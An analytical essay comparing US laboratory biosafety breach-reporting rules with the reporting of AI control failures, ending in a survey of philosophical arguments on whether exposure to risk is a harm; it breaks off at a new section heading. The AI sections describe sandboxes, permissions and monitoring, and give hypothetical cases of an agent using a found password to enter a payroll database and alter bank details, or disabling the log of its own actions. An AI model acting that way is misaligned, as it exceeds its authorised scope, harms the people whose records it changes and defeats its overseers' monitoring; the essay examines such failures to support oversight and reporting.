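# Biosafety containment breach reporting as a precedent for AI control failures

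## How laboratories contain pathogens and developers contain AI systems

Biosafety is the practice of protecting laboratory workers and the public from the dangerous microbes that laboratories study. As part of that practice, a laboratory in the United States that holds one of the most dangerous pathogens must tell the government when the pathogen gets past its containment, even if nobody falls ill. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar problem, because their systems sometimes cross the limits set for them and may do so without causing damage.

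When a needle carrying one of those pathogens pricks a worker, the laboratory must report it even if no infection follows. The parallel question for AI is whether a developer should have to report when an AI agent, a system that acts on a computer by itself, takes a harmless step outside its limits. The laboratory rules are a precedent only in the everyday sense of a model to reason from, and they do not legally bind AI developers.

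### The laboratory from the inside out

The University of North Carolina's *Biological Safety Manual* counts barriers, safety equipment, protective clothing and working practices as parts of containment, and ranks strict adherence to good technique as the most important. A researcher who opens a tube on the bench when the rules require a biosafety cabinet has therefore breached containment, even if all the equipment worked.

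The primary barrier is the containment closest to the pathogen. The main device is the biological safety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure that traps splashes and aerosols (fine airborne droplets) from laboratory work. The most secure type is gas-tight, with one filter for incoming air and two for outgoing air. Another primary barrier is the sealed centrifuge cup, which catches the leak if a tube cracks while spinning.

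Workers also wear gloves, a gown, goggles, and perhaps a respirator. This clothing usually backs up the cabinet, but it may become the primary barrier in work that can't be done in a cabinet, such as fieldwork or certain examinations of dead animals. The most elaborate protective clothing is a full-body suit with its own air supply. The pressure inside is higher than in the room, so air flows out through a tear instead of in.

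The secondary barrier consists of the laboratory room and its doors, anterooms, airlocks and ventilation. In a high-containment laboratory, the ventilation draws air from the corridor into the room, so clean air moves towards the pathogen, as it does when it flows out of a pressurised suit.

Laboratories sterilise their waste before it leaves, because it would otherwise carry the pathogen out. They commonly use an autoclave, a chamber that applies high-pressure saturated steam, but may burn the waste instead. Some facilities also decontaminate their liquid waste before it reaches the drains.

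Which barrier counts as primary depends on the work. Agricultural laboratories that keep large or loose-housed animals cannot contain them in cabinets, and UNC notes that designers make the building itself serve as a primary barrier. Virus in the air of a room in such a laboratory is still behind the primary barrier, whereas in an ordinary laboratory it would already have escaped. This difference affects reporting, because the main US rule depends on whether a pathogen has passed the primary barrier.

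### Four levels of containment

US laboratories use four biosafety levels (BSL-1 to BSL-4) to match containment to the hazard, with each level building on the one below. The table draws on *Biosafety Levels*, a guide from the federal Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), and on a training lesson from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

| Level | Hazard | Example | Typical containment |
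|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Not known to cause disease consistently in healthy adults | Harmless strain of *E. coli* | Standard good practice, easily cleaned surfaces |
| BSL-2 | Moderate risk if inhaled, swallowed or in contact with skin | *Staphylococcus aureus* | Coats and gloves, self-closing doors that lock, eyewash, means of decontaminating waste |
| BSL-3 | Possibly lethal infection through the air | *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* | All experiments in a cabinet or sealed enclosure, inward airflow |
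| BSL-4 | Life-threatening infection with a high risk of spread by aerosol, often with no vaccine or treatment | Ebola and Marburg viruses | Isolated zone or separate building, gas-tight cabinets or air-supplied suits |

A biosafety level describes the laboratory and the work done there, while a separate scale of "risk groups" ranks microbes by their capacity to cause disease and spread. A microbe in risk group 3 does not automatically need a BSL-3 laboratory, because the level also depends on the planned procedures, some of which produce far more aerosol than others. Someone has to assess each experiment and choose the level.

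The levels are also advisory. They come from a manual that the CDC and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) have published since 1984. The current edition, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, stresses in its foreword that it is not intended as a regulatory document, though it acknowledges that some people use it as one. Any enforceable duty to report a breach has to come from another source.

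### From breach to outbreak

Suppose a tube of tuberculosis bacteria cracks in a centrifuge and the cup around it has a bad seal. This is a breach, meaning that a barrier has failed. If a technician lifts the lid and breathes in the droplets, that is an exposure, meaning actual or reasonably suspected contact between a person and a pathogen. If the bacteria then establish themselves in the technician's lungs, the technician has a laboratory-acquired infection. The technician may fall ill, and may infect a colleague or a family member.

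The risk assessment before an experiment follows the same order. ASPR describes it as working out which activities could expose someone, how likely an exposure is to cause infection, and what an infection would probably lead to. These are separate uncertainties, so the sequence can stop at any step. The lid may stay shut until the droplets settle, a respirator may filter them out, the technician's immune system may deal with the few that get through, and prompt isolation can keep an infection to one person. A needle-stick breaks the glove and the skin in one movement, so breach and exposure happen together, but infection still may not follow.

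Most reported chains stop early. Laboratories reported 273 releases to the Federal Select Agent Program in 2024, and none led to illness, death or spread from person to person. A "release" here is an event that exposes a worker or lets the pathogen past the primary barriers, so it covers the first two links of the chain. The figure does not show what happens after a breach that nobody reports.

### Who oversees the laboratories

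The Federal Select Agent Program, which the CDC runs jointly with the Department of Agriculture, is one of the two federal bodies that matter most for reporting. It regulates anyone who holds a "select agent", a pathogen or toxin on a federal list of those that could pose a severe threat to people, animals or plants. The list includes the poison ricin and the pathogens that cause anthrax, smallpox and foot-and-mouth disease. At the end of 2024, the program had 230 registered entities, of which universities were the largest group, and 8,902 people had its approval to handle the agents. It carried out 196 inspections that year. It can suspend or revoke a registration but did neither in 2024.

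The NIH attaches conditions to its funding for biomedical research, including guidelines for experiments with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. Roughly, these conditions apply to a laboratory because of its funding, whereas the select agent rules apply because of the pathogens it handles, and many laboratories are subject to both.

### What it means to contain an AI system

A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of text. When Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote its first safety policy in 2023, language models were essentially chat windows. In announcing a rewrite of that policy, Anthropic (2026) said they can now browse the web, write and run code, operate computers and carry out long sequences of actions unaided. An AI agent is a model set up to work this way. A person gives it a task and tools, and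 it chooses the steps.

Developers contain agents with a combination of sandboxes, permissions and monitoring. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment where an agent can run code and change files without affecting anything outside. Permissions determine which files, accounts, websites and commands the agent may use. Together, the permissions and the task instructions define the agent's authorised scope, meaning the systems and data it may use and the actions it may take for that task. People or other programs monitor the agent by watching what it does or reading the records afterwards.

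Some of these measures can stop an action, while others can only reveal it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), an August assessment of the dangers of the company's own models, lists sandboxes, review of proposed code changes and automatic filters as blocking measures, and treats monitoring after the fact separately. The company has broader plans for monitoring. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to keeping central logs of all critical AI development work and having AI search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, including the AI systems themselves.

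AI containment is similar enough to laboratory containment for the comparison to be useful. A sandbox directly surrounds the hazard, as a safety cabinet does, and the company's wider network controls surround the sandbox, as a room surrounds the cabinet. Both settings also rely on written rules. An agent may be technically able to open a folder that its instructions put off limits, just as a researcher can always open a tube on the bench. Opening the folder is a breach even though no technical control failed.

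An AI control failure is an event in which an AI system acts outside its authorised scope or prevents its overseers from monitoring, correcting or stopping it. For example, an agent might edit files in a project it had no permission to touch, or switch off the log of its own actions. Neither requires malice, since the agent may have misread an instruction. The definition excludes wrong answers to questions the system had permission to answer, which are errors, and cases where a person talks a chatbot into helping with a crime, which are misuse.

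AI control failures also follow a chain of events. A company might ask an agent to repair a reporting tool, and the agent might find a password and use it to enter the payroll database, which is outside its task. That crosses a limit. If the agent looks around and leaves without changing any records, the chain ends there. If it changes an employee's bank details, the crossing has had a real-world effect, which somebody may still notice and reverse before payday. If nobody does and the employee goes unpaid, there is harm. A rule that applies only after harm occurs would cover only the last case, although the agent crossed the same limit in all three.

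### The borrowed levels

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework of AI Safety Levels (ASLs) modelled loosely on biosafety levels. More capable models would need stricter safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks soon afterwards.

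Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and activated the ASL-3 safeguards for relevant models in May 2025. It left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more. At first an ASL could describe a model as well as the safeguards around it. From October 2024 the term covered only safeguards, which brought it closer to biosafety levels, which describe laboratories rather than microbes. By March 2025 Anthropic had concluded that dangerous capabilities do not naturally fall into discrete levels.

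A large part of the trouble was that Anthropic often could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, whereas a microbiologist choosing a biosafety level usually knows what the pathogen is and what it has done to people before. Anthropic's models did well enough on quick tests of biological knowledge that the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic says it also changed course because the political climate had turned against regulation and because one company might be unable to build the safeguards for the higher levels alone.

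Version 3.0 of the policy, in force from 24 February 2026, kept the levels only as labels for safeguards already in place. Anthropic judged a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" for future models and asked instead what argument a developer should be able to make that its systems are safe. It has since amended the policy four times. The notes on the first three amendments describe clearer thresholds and new arrangements for outside review, but no return to the old system of levels. In early December, Anthropic still listed version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, as current.

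Anthropic borrowed the laboratory practice of grading safeguards in advance, not the practice of reporting breaches, so this history did not test laboratory-style reporting. ASL-3, the highest level Anthropic put into practice, was also aimed mainly at people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons or trying to steal the model, and much less at an agent exceeding its authorised scope. Breach reporting does not require agreement on how many levels there should be. Under the select agent rules, a laboratory must report a release whatever its biosafety level, because the duty depends on which pathogen was involved and whether it exposed someone or got past the primary barriers.

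## Which laboratory breaches must be reported when nobody falls ill

US laboratories have to report some breaches that hurt nobody. Two sets of federal rules, the select agent regulations and the NIH's guidelines, determine which ones. Their reporting triggers differ, so an accident can be reportable under both, one or neither. Both are being revised. The CDC proposed a definition of "release" in January 2024, and NIH proposed new reporting triggers in August 2026.

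### Exposure or escape

Under the select agent regulations, a laboratory must notify the CDC or the Agriculture Department immediately when it discovers a release that causes occupational exposure or a release "outside of the primary barriers of the biocontainment area". This requirement is in section 73.19 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, *Select Agents and Toxins*, as of 18 August 2026).

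A laboratory has to report an event if a pathogen reaches a person or gets past the primary barrier, even if nobody falls ill. If a contaminated needle pricks a researcher whose hands are inside a safety cabinet, the pathogen has reached a person without escaping the cabinet. A vial that breaks outside the cabinet also has to be reported, because the pathogen is past the primary barrier, though people in the room wearing respirators may not have breathed anything in.

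The regulations define occupational exposure as "reasonably anticipated" contact with a select agent that may result from an employee's duties. The contact can be through the skin, eyes or mucous membranes, through a puncture, or by breathing in an aerosol. This wording seems to describe a risk of the job more than a specific event, but the program applies it to events. In practice, a laboratory must report a possible exposure even without proof of contact. For example, a technician who was standing beside a spill can't know whether any droplets reached the lungs.

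*When to Report* (2018), a Federal Select Agent Program training session for laboratories' compliance officials, states that an exposure "does not need to result in a laboratory-acquired infection" to be reportable. Exposure may be direct or by proximity, so it can include a colleague nearby as well as the person holding the tube. The program had 666 release reports for 2015 to 2017, and none of those releases led to illness, death or spread outside a laboratory, so a rule that required reports only after someone fell ill would have produced none of them.

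According to the instructions in the Federal Select Agent Program's *Report of a Release/Loss/Theft (APHIS/CDC Form 3)*, a laboratory states separately whether the pathogen got outside containment, whether anyone was potentially exposed and whether an infection followed. It can answer "not currently known" for infection. The form also lists event types to tick, including animal bites, spills, needle-sticks, failed protective equipment, failed decontamination and work on an open bench, which need not involve an accident in the ordinary sense.

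### The pathogen has to be on the list

These requirements apply only to select agents. The tuberculosis bacteria in the earlier example of a cracked centrifuge tube are not on the select agent list, although laboratories handle them at biosafety level 3. The select agent rule would therefore not require the laboratory to report anything, even if the technician fell ill.

For toxins, the duty to report also depends on quantity. The regulations do not cover a researcher who never controls more than 1,000 milligrams of ricin or 1 milligram of botulinum neurotoxin, so a spill from a smaller stock does not have to be reported under them. They also do not cover dead pathogens, and the government can exclude a weakened strain if a laboratory applies and shows that it poses no severe threat.

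However, laboratories that are exempt from registration must still report. They filed 339 of the 666 reports from 2015 to 2017, slightly more than registered laboratories did. Loss of containment accounted for 98% of the exempt laboratories' reports, whereas registered laboratories more often reported spills and failures of protective equipment. This is probably because a diagnostic laboratory may not find out what is in a patient's sample until after its staff have worked on it.

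Whether a laboratory must report a spill can depend on whether the organism is on the list. The CDC removed three species of *Brucella* from the list, effective 16 January 2025 (Federal Register, 2024). These bacteria cause brucellosis, a flu-like disease that people usually catch from infected animals or animal products. Until that date, a laboratory that spilled one of them outside a cabinet had to report the spill as a release. The removal ended that requirement, although the bacteria were no less infectious and several laboratories had told the CDC that they would have no difficulty keeping the same level 3 precautions.

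One commenter had objected to the removal for this reason. The commenter said that *Brucella* was the infection clinical laboratories most often reported among their own workers, and that hospitals would probably stop reporting exposures once it left the list. The CDC responded in *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), the proposal that preceded the change. The agency agreed that a small dose can infect, but pointed out that the disease rarely kills, hardly spreads between people and responds to antibiotics.

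The select agent list comes from a 2002 bioterrorism law and covers microbes that could severely threaten the public. A microbe that doesn't meet that standard can still be more likely than most to infect the person working with it. The list is therefore a reasonable guide to which breaches could become a public emergency, but a poorer guide to which ones endanger laboratory staff.

### Needles, gloves and a power cut

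The program teaches the rule through worked cases, which are more informative than the definitions. In the simplest one, a researcher is about to inoculate a ferret with highly pathogenic avian influenza and sticks a needle into their own hand. The wound bleeds, the researcher gets first aid, and the occupational health service starts a fever watch, monitoring the researcher's temperature for early signs of infection. The laboratory has to report the incident without waiting to see whether a fever develops, because the needle was contaminated.

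The Federal Select Agent Program's *APHIS/CDC Forms 3 and 4 Overview and Updates* (2023) includes a harder case. A worker in a maximum-containment animal laboratory is handling mice in a safety cabinet for an Ebola study and notices a small hole in one finger of the glove attached to the pressurised suit. The training's correct answer to whether the laboratory must report this is "maybe", depending on whether the mice were infected with Ebola at the time. Among the answers the program rejected were that laboratories must report any breach at this level of containment, and that there is no breach while the work is inside a cabinet.

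So a hole in the suit is reportable only if a select agent is present that could get in through it. This rule makes sense for finding people who need medical attention, since a worker handling healthy mice needs none, but it works less well for learning how often gloves fail. The glove is just as defective when the mice are healthy, and the worker might have put it on a week later, after the mice had been infected.

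In another of the agencies' examples, a safety cabinet loses power for 30 seconds. The stopped fan may have let something out, though in so short a time it may well not have. The case is reportable because the laboratory began monitoring for fever, and so in effect accepted that there was reason to suspect exposure.

That reasoning follows the definition, but it could lead two laboratories to different conclusions after the same power cut. A cautious laboratory that monitors its worker would have a reportable exposure, while one that carried on as normal might conclude that it had nothing to report. The definition does not allow this difference, because the test is whether exposure was reasonable to expect, not what the laboratory did next. But somebody has to make that judgement, and medical follow-up is the most visible sign of how they made it.

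### Which barrier counts

The other half of the trigger, escape past the primary barriers, depends on which barrier the laboratory treats as primary, so it is less objective than it looks.

The 2018 training described a sample of *Yersinia pestis*, the plague bacterium, spinning in a centrifuge at biosafety level 3. The safety cup around the sample malfunctions and the contents leak into the machine. Everyone in the area is wearing a powered respirator, which supplies filtered air. In this version, the centrifuge is inside a safety cabinet, and the program said the laboratory did not need to report the leak because the bacteria stayed within primary containment. Under the agencies' 2010 guidance, a centrifuge leak was reportable, but the cabinet changed the answer in this case.

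A sealed centrifuge cup is a primary barrier, and it failed in both versions. On an open bench, the bacteria would escape into the air of the room, but in the 2018 case they escaped into a cabinet, which is another primary barrier. The regulation refers to "barriers" in the plural, and the program evidently reads this to mean that the agent must get past all of them.

The respirators are relevant to whether anyone was exposed, but they did not determine whether the laboratory had to report. If the centrifuge had been on the bench, the laboratory would have had to report even if good respirators had protected every worker in the room, because the plague bacteria would have been outside the primary barriers.

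A laboratory handling the deadliest viruses may have less to report after a floor spill than one handling milder pathogens, even after what looks like the same accident. The 2018 training's examples of breaches include plant material containing a select agent falling to the floor outside a cabinet at biosafety level 2, and someone dropping culture plates while carrying them from the incubator to the cabinet at level 3. Yet in the agencies' worked cases, a spill on the floor of a maximum-containment suit laboratory is not reportable.

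The best explanation is that the room in a suit laboratory contains the virus, as a cabinet does in other laboratories and the building does in a laboratory for large animals. A virus on the floor is still behind the barrier that separates it from unprotected people. The suit then becomes the critical point, and the 2018 training's example of a breach at level 4 was accordingly "a large gash" in a suit during the dissection of infected animals.

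This rule keeps the agencies from having to process every leak that a second barrier caught, and it directs their attention to cases where a person was at risk or no further barrier remained. However, the agencies do not hear about failures of the first barrier when the second one holds. If a manufacturer sold a bad batch of centrifuge cups, laboratories with cabinets around their centrifuges would discover the problem early and safely, but the rule would not require them to tell anyone, and laboratories using the same cups on an open bench would discover it through a release.

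### Missing material and material in the wrong place

The select agent regulations are stricter about theft and loss. A laboratory must report either one immediately to the CDC or the Agriculture Department and to an appropriate law enforcement agency, even if it later recovers the material or identifies who was responsible. The 2018 training defined theft as unauthorised removal of the agent and loss as "failure to account for" it, so neither requires anybody to have come into contact with the agent.

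Suppose that a vial of anthrax bacteria is missing for six hours and turns up in the wrong freezer. The vial stayed closed, and a careless colleague probably misplaced it. The laboratory must still report a loss, because for six hours its staff did not know where the bacteria were. The reporting form has fields for the date of recovery and the length of time the material was missing, so the agencies plainly expect reports about material that has since been found.

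The same logic applies to animals. If two mice infected with a select agent virus disappear from their cage, the virus is gone too, and the loss could be reportable. The regulations require an accurate count of infected animals for this sort of reason. They exclude animals given a toxin on the CDC's list, presumably because a toxin, unlike a virus, does not multiply in the animal and spread to others. If those animals went missing, it might not count as a loss under the regulations.

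A rule that requires laboratories to report losses works only if their records would show that a vial is missing. Registered laboratories must keep a current inventory of every agent in long-term storage, including the building, room and freezer where it is stored, and record who removed it and who returned it.

Similar rules apply to shipments. The recipient must notify the agencies immediately if a package is more than 48 hours late, or is damaged badly enough that a release may have occurred. The laboratory must report before it knows whether the courier is just slow or the inner container is intact.

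A pathogen can also turn up where nobody expected it. Laboratories often inactivate samples, which means killing the pathogen while preserving the features researchers want to study. Researchers can then work on the samples with fewer precautions. In one of the 2018 cases, a researcher in a level 2 laboratory notices that some samples lack the usual label for inactivated material. The samples turn out to contain live pathogen that belongs at level 3. Nobody has opened them, but they have been unsecured for three days.

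The program considered this reportable because the samples contained a select agent and were outside the space registered for it. The case is among the furthest from harm of all the agencies' cases, since there was no spill, no known exposure, and every container was closed. But the procedure that should have made the samples safe had failed, as had the check that should have caught the mistake.

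### An attempt to define "release"

The regulations use the word "release" without defining it, which is one reason the worked cases carry so much weight. In January 2024 the CDC proposed a definition, explaining that it would help laboratories understand what to report. A release would be any of five things:

- an incident that exposes a worker to a select agent;
- an incident that exposes an animal or plant to one;
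- a failure of containment equipment that makes it reasonable to expect a release;
- a failure of protective equipment, or a breach in it, in the presence of a select agent;
- a failure of biosafety procedures that makes it reasonable to expect that the agent was outside containment.

The Ebola glove case would have the same result as in the training, but for a simpler reason. If the mice were infected, the hole would count as a release because it was a breach in protective equipment in the presence of a select agent, and nobody would have to decide whether the virus could have touched the skin. If the mice were healthy, there would be no release.

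The leaking centrifuge is less clear. The safety cup is equipment for containing the agent, and it failed and let plague bacteria out. The definition does not mention primary barriers, so read literally it would make the leak reportable again, even inside a cabinet. But it also defines a release using the word "released," so a laboratory could answer that nothing had been released in the relevant sense while the cabinet held. The proposal would have replaced a dispute over the meaning of "primary barriers" with one over the meaning of "released."

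The CDC has not yet put the definition into force. When it finalised the changes to the list in December 2024, it held back the definitions and the other administrative changes for a separate rule, saying it wanted to avoid delaying the list. As of 18 August 2026, the regulations still contained no definition of release, theft or loss, and laboratories were working from the two-part trigger and the agencies' guidance on it.

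### What NIH requires now

The NIH's current guidelines cover research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, so an accident with an unmodified microbe is generally outside them, however dangerous the microbe is. According to the NIH's *FAQs on Incident Reporting*, institutions must report any "significant problems", violations of the guidelines, and significant accidents or illnesses related to the research.

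Institutions must notify NIH immediately of some accidents, and unlike in the select agent rule, which ones depends on the biosafety level. At level 2, immediate notice is required for spills and accidents that result in an overt exposure. At levels 3 and 4, it is also required for those that result in a potential exposure. "Overt" seems to mean that the exposure plainly happened. If a modified virus splashes into a technician's eye, the exposure is overt at any level. If a technician's respirator slips near a spill and nobody can tell whether any virus got in, the exposure is only potential, so the institution must notify NIH immediately if the laboratory is at level 3 but not if it is at level 2.

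The uncertain exposure at level 2 may still be reportable on the slower timetable, because NIH also asks for reports of accidents that lead to a breach of containment. Its examples include a skin puncture from a needle containing recombinant DNA, the escape of a genetically modified animal, and a spill of high-risk material outside a safety cabinet. These accidents are reportable even if nobody is infected, and so is a failure to follow the required containment practices.

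Institutions generally need not report minor spills of low-risk agents if staff cleaned them up properly and nothing breached containment. Words such as "minor", "significant" and "low-risk" leave much to judgement, so two careful institutions could reach different conclusions about the same spill. NIH invites institutions to ask when they are unsure. This reliance on judgement is probably unavoidable in guidelines that cover everything from harmless laboratory bacteria to modified level 4 viruses.

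### The August 2026 draft

NIH wants to replace these guidelines with a broader policy. The draft in its *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend to unmodified microbes that cause human disease, toxins, and prions (misfolded proteins that can cause brain disease). It would also apply to research that NIH doesn't fund, if the institution receives any NIH money. At many universities, the policy would cover the tuberculosis accident, which the select agent rule doesn't cover and the current guidelines don't cover if the bacteria are unmodified.

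The trigger would become very wide at levels 3 and 4, where NIH would require a report of any incident. This includes potential exposures that involve an injury or lead someone to seek medical treatment, and potential releases from failures of equipment or facilities, "even when redundant systems were functioning properly". In the plague centrifuge case, the select agent program excused the laboratory because the cabinet held. The NIH draft appears to require a report of the failed cup anyway, since the cabinet is the redundant system.

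Plague, however, is a select agent, and the draft allows research that another federal agency also regulates to proceed under that agency's oversight once it has the necessary approvals. It is unclear whether the laboratory would still have to report the leak to NIH. If not, the more demanding trigger might not cover some of the most dangerous pathogens. NIH could clarify this with a sentence in the final policy.

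The draft would instead loosen reporting at level 2, where an exposure would be reportable to NIH if it required treatment specific to the agent, beyond basic first aid. In a side-by-side summary of the changes, NIH (2026) lists animal bites, scratches and escapes at levels 1 and 2 as examples of incidents that would be handled within the institution. NIH currently gives the escape of a genetically modified animal as an example of a reportable incident. Under the draft, the institution's biosafety committee would review the escape, and NIH would receive a report only if the escape met one of the other triggers.

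Treatment is an easy test to verify, but it is an imperfect measure of danger. Under this test, an institution reports a level 2 needle-stick with a modified virus to NIH if a drug exists for that virus and the worker takes it. If there is no drug, the worker washes the wound and waits, and the test is not met, even though the worker may be in a worse position. The current guidelines would treat both cases as overt exposures and require immediate notice.

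The draft may still cover the untreatable case, because at every biosafety level it would require reports of any "confirmed or potential" laboratory-acquired infection. It does not define "potential", which is probably its most important ambiguity for level 2 laboratories. If every needle-stick counts as a potential infection, the treatment test at level 2 makes almost no difference to what must be reported. If an infection counts as potential only once a worker has symptoms or a suspicious test result, a serious exposure could go unreported to NIH until then.

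A loss of containment that could put the community at risk would also be reportable at every level, as would a compliance violation, such as starting research without the biosafety committee's approval. An institution would therefore have to tell NIH about a missing approval for harmless-looking work, but might not have to report an escaped level 2 mouse. Reporting the missing approval has some justification, because the approval process is how an institution finds out whether the work is harmless, and a laboratory that skips it has removed a check on everything that follows. But the requirement is hard to reconcile with the draft's description of reportable incidents as ones that pose "a significant risk to human health".

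Research monkeys can carry herpes B, a virus that can infect people, even when nobody is studying it. Under the draft, if a scratched worker takes preventive medicine against a virus the animal happened to carry, the institution would not have to report to NIH unless the worker becomes infected. If the virus were the subject of the experiment and the worker needed the same medicine, the scratch could be reportable even without an infection.

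It is hard to predict whether NIH would receive more reports overall, because the draft covers a wider range of research and lowers the reporting threshold at levels 3 and 4, but raises it at level 2. NIH would learn more about near misses in the most secure laboratories and less about minor exposures and escapes in ordinary ones. Institutions would handle those minor incidents and publish them themselves.

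The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. Under the draft, the policy takes effect six months after NIH publishes the final version, so it could not apply before April 2027. For now, the current guidelines apply.

### The triggers side by side

The table shows when each rule requires a report to the federal government and gives an example of an event that does not trigger that requirement.

| Rule | Status | Trigger | Outside the trigger |
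|---|---|---|---|
| Select agent release | In force | Occupational exposure, or release outside the primary barriers | Leak that stays inside a safety cabinet and exposes nobody |
| Select agent theft or loss | In force | Material stolen or unaccounted for, even if later recovered | Missing toxin from a stock below the regulated amount |
| CDC definition of release | Proposed January 2024; not in the regulations as of 18 August 2026 | Exposure of a worker, animal or plant; failed protective equipment near an agent; failed equipment or procedure that probably let the agent out | Torn glove with no select agent present |
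| NIH guidelines, level 2 | In force | Overt exposure immediately; other significant accidents, breaches of containment and violations within 30 days | Minor, properly cleaned spill of a low-risk agent with no breach of containment |
| NIH guidelines, levels 3 and 4 | In force | Overt or potential exposure immediately; other significant accidents, breaches of containment and violations within 30 days | Accident with an unmodified microbe in research involving no recombinant or synthetic genetic material |
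| NIH draft, level 2 | Proposed August 2026 | Exposure that needs agent-specific treatment | Animal scratch that needs only first aid |
| NIH draft, levels 3 and 4 | Proposed August 2026 | Any incident, including equipment failures that a backup system caught | Preventive treatment for a virus not under study, unless infection follows |
| NIH draft, every level | Proposed August 2026 | Confirmed or potential laboratory-acquired infection; loss of containment with possible community risk; compliance violation | Escape of a level 1 or 2 animal that poses no risk to the community |

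## Whether a harmless breach is a harm, a wrong or a warning

Reporting takes a laboratory's time and sometimes embarrasses it, so a rule that requires reports of events that hurt nobody needs a justification. The breach may be a warning that people can use to prevent a later injury. Exposure to danger may itself harm the person exposed, whatever happens next. Or the laboratory may have wronged people by breaking the terms on which they accepted its work, in which case it owes them an explanation. All three reasons support reporting an ordinary needle-stick, but they have different implications for less ordinary breaches and for what is bad about losing control of an AI system.

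### The breach as a warning

The warning account assumes that safety rules exist only to prevent injuries and other ordinary losses. A breach that injured nobody therefore matters only for what people can learn from it or do about it. They can learn from it because harmless and harmful breaches tend to have the same causes. When a glove tears at a weak seam, for example, whether an infection follows depends largely on the dose and on luck. They can do something about it because infections take time to develop, so a doctor may be able to treat an exposed worker before symptoms appear. The laboratory ought to report the breach if doing so makes learning or treatment more likely and the burden of reporting is smaller than the harm from the injuries it helps to prevent.

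The warning account makes the duty to report depend on whether anyone can use the report. Suppose a worker is stuck by a needle carrying a virus that has no treatment, and is now past the point of falling ill or infecting anyone else. If this is the five-hundredth such accident with the same model of syringe, investigators would learn almost nothing from it. On the warning account, the laboratory could then tell no one, but most people would think it still owed the worker something.

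A defender can reply that laboratories are badly placed to judge which reports are useless. An agency that hears only about surprising needle-sticks can't work out how common ordinary ones are or whether a new syringe has halved them. This is a good argument for requiring reports with few exceptions, but it doesn't explain why failing to report would still seem objectionable when everyone knew that the report would change nothing.

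### Exposure as a harm

Finkelstein (2003) argued in *Is Risk a Harm?* that exposure to risk is itself a harm. Most people in this debate follow the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg in defining a harm as a setback to a legitimate interest. Finkelstein adds that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks. Exposing somebody to a pathogen imposes such a risk, so it sets back that interest and leaves the person worse off, even if no infection follows.

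Critics mostly attack the idea that people have an interest in avoiding risk separate from their interest in avoiding injury. Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, uses the example of a man who wants snow in the mountains only so that he can ski. The snow falls, but he never goes skiing, so getting the snow he wanted does him no good. A technician likewise wants to avoid exposure in order to avoid disease, so on this reasoning an exposure that causes no disease takes away nothing of value. Bowen allows that some people may want to avoid risk for its own sake. But then a spill would harm one technician and not the colleague at the next bench, because they had different reasons for disliking spills.

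Bowen's other main objection is about how the harms add up. If an electric shock does 100 units of harm, and risk is a harm in proportion to its probability, then a person with a 50% chance of receiving the shock suffers 50 units before anything happens, and a person with a 25% chance suffers 25. If both then receive the shock, their totals are 150 and 125, although they have had the same injury. Finkelstein answers that the injury absorbs the harm of the risk, so each total is 100. Bowen replies that the shock itself must then have added 50 units for the first person and 75 for the second, and it is hard to see why the same shock should do more harm to the person who was less likely to receive it.

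This would be a serious problem for a court that had to award damages for both the risk and the injury, but it matters less for reporting, where nobody has to calculate a total.

Rowe (2021), in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, asks how a probability could set back anyone's interests. In one example, Beth secretly points a revolver at Adam and pulls the trigger, believing that it holds one live round, but the round is a blank. Beth acts very wrongly, but the risk exists only in her mind and does nothing to Adam.

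Rowe uses another example for risks that exist outside anyone's mind. A lottery machine holding 20 balls will fire a gun at Adam if it draws number 13. If someone who could predict the draw perfectly told a guardian looking after Adam's interests that number 13 would not come up, the guardian would pay nothing to stop the machine. Rowe concludes that the risk itself was not harming Adam, since otherwise the guardian would have had a reason to remove it.

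Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, answers by redefining risk as an objective probability, which is the best judgement anyone could make with all the relevant facts. If a perfect prediction is possible, the probability of drawing number 13 was zero and Adam was never at risk, so the example proves nothing. If it isn't possible, the risk was real and the guardian had something to pay for. Risk is then a fact about the world, like the temperature, which can make a run unsafe whether or not the runner has checked a thermometer.

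The reply works, but it is hard to build a rule on. It makes whether a scratch put a worker at risk depend on how much an ideal observer could have known about the worker's immune system and the bacteria on the needle, which no laboratory could find out. Rowe anticipated this difficulty, noting that people usually have no access to objective risks and so can't easily use them to decide what to do.

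Regulators often express risk as a frequency, meaning the share of people in similar circumstances who come to harm. *Risk, Death and Harm* (Adler, 2003) argues that there is no moral basis for using risk in this sense to guide regulation, and that imposing it should not create liability if liability requires harm.

Other defenders have looked for a different interest that risk might set back, and the legal philosopher John Oberdiek proposed autonomy. On his account, a trap hidden on a path takes away a safe route even from a walker who goes another way. Bowen objects that this covers too few people, since a baby or a sleeping person has no choices to lose at that moment, yet endangering them plainly matters.

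Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, argues that imposing a risk on someone can harm them by damaging their dignity. Somebody who shoots at you and misses has treated your life as worthless, which Placani counts as a harm as well as a wrong. The argument is persuasive for attempted murder but fits laboratories poorly, because Placani defends it only for risks that a person imposes intentionally, without consent and with the aim of causing harm. Placani thinks carelessness can sometimes damage dignity too, but doesn't say when.

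Placani was arguing partly against the philosopher Stephen Perry, who holds that a risk may be a wrong but cannot be a harm. Perry's position on harm seems to be the more popular one. Zhou's recent *Undesirably risky affairs* defends the view that unwanted risk can harm people, but describes that view as widely unpopular and its denial as dominant.

### Broken terms

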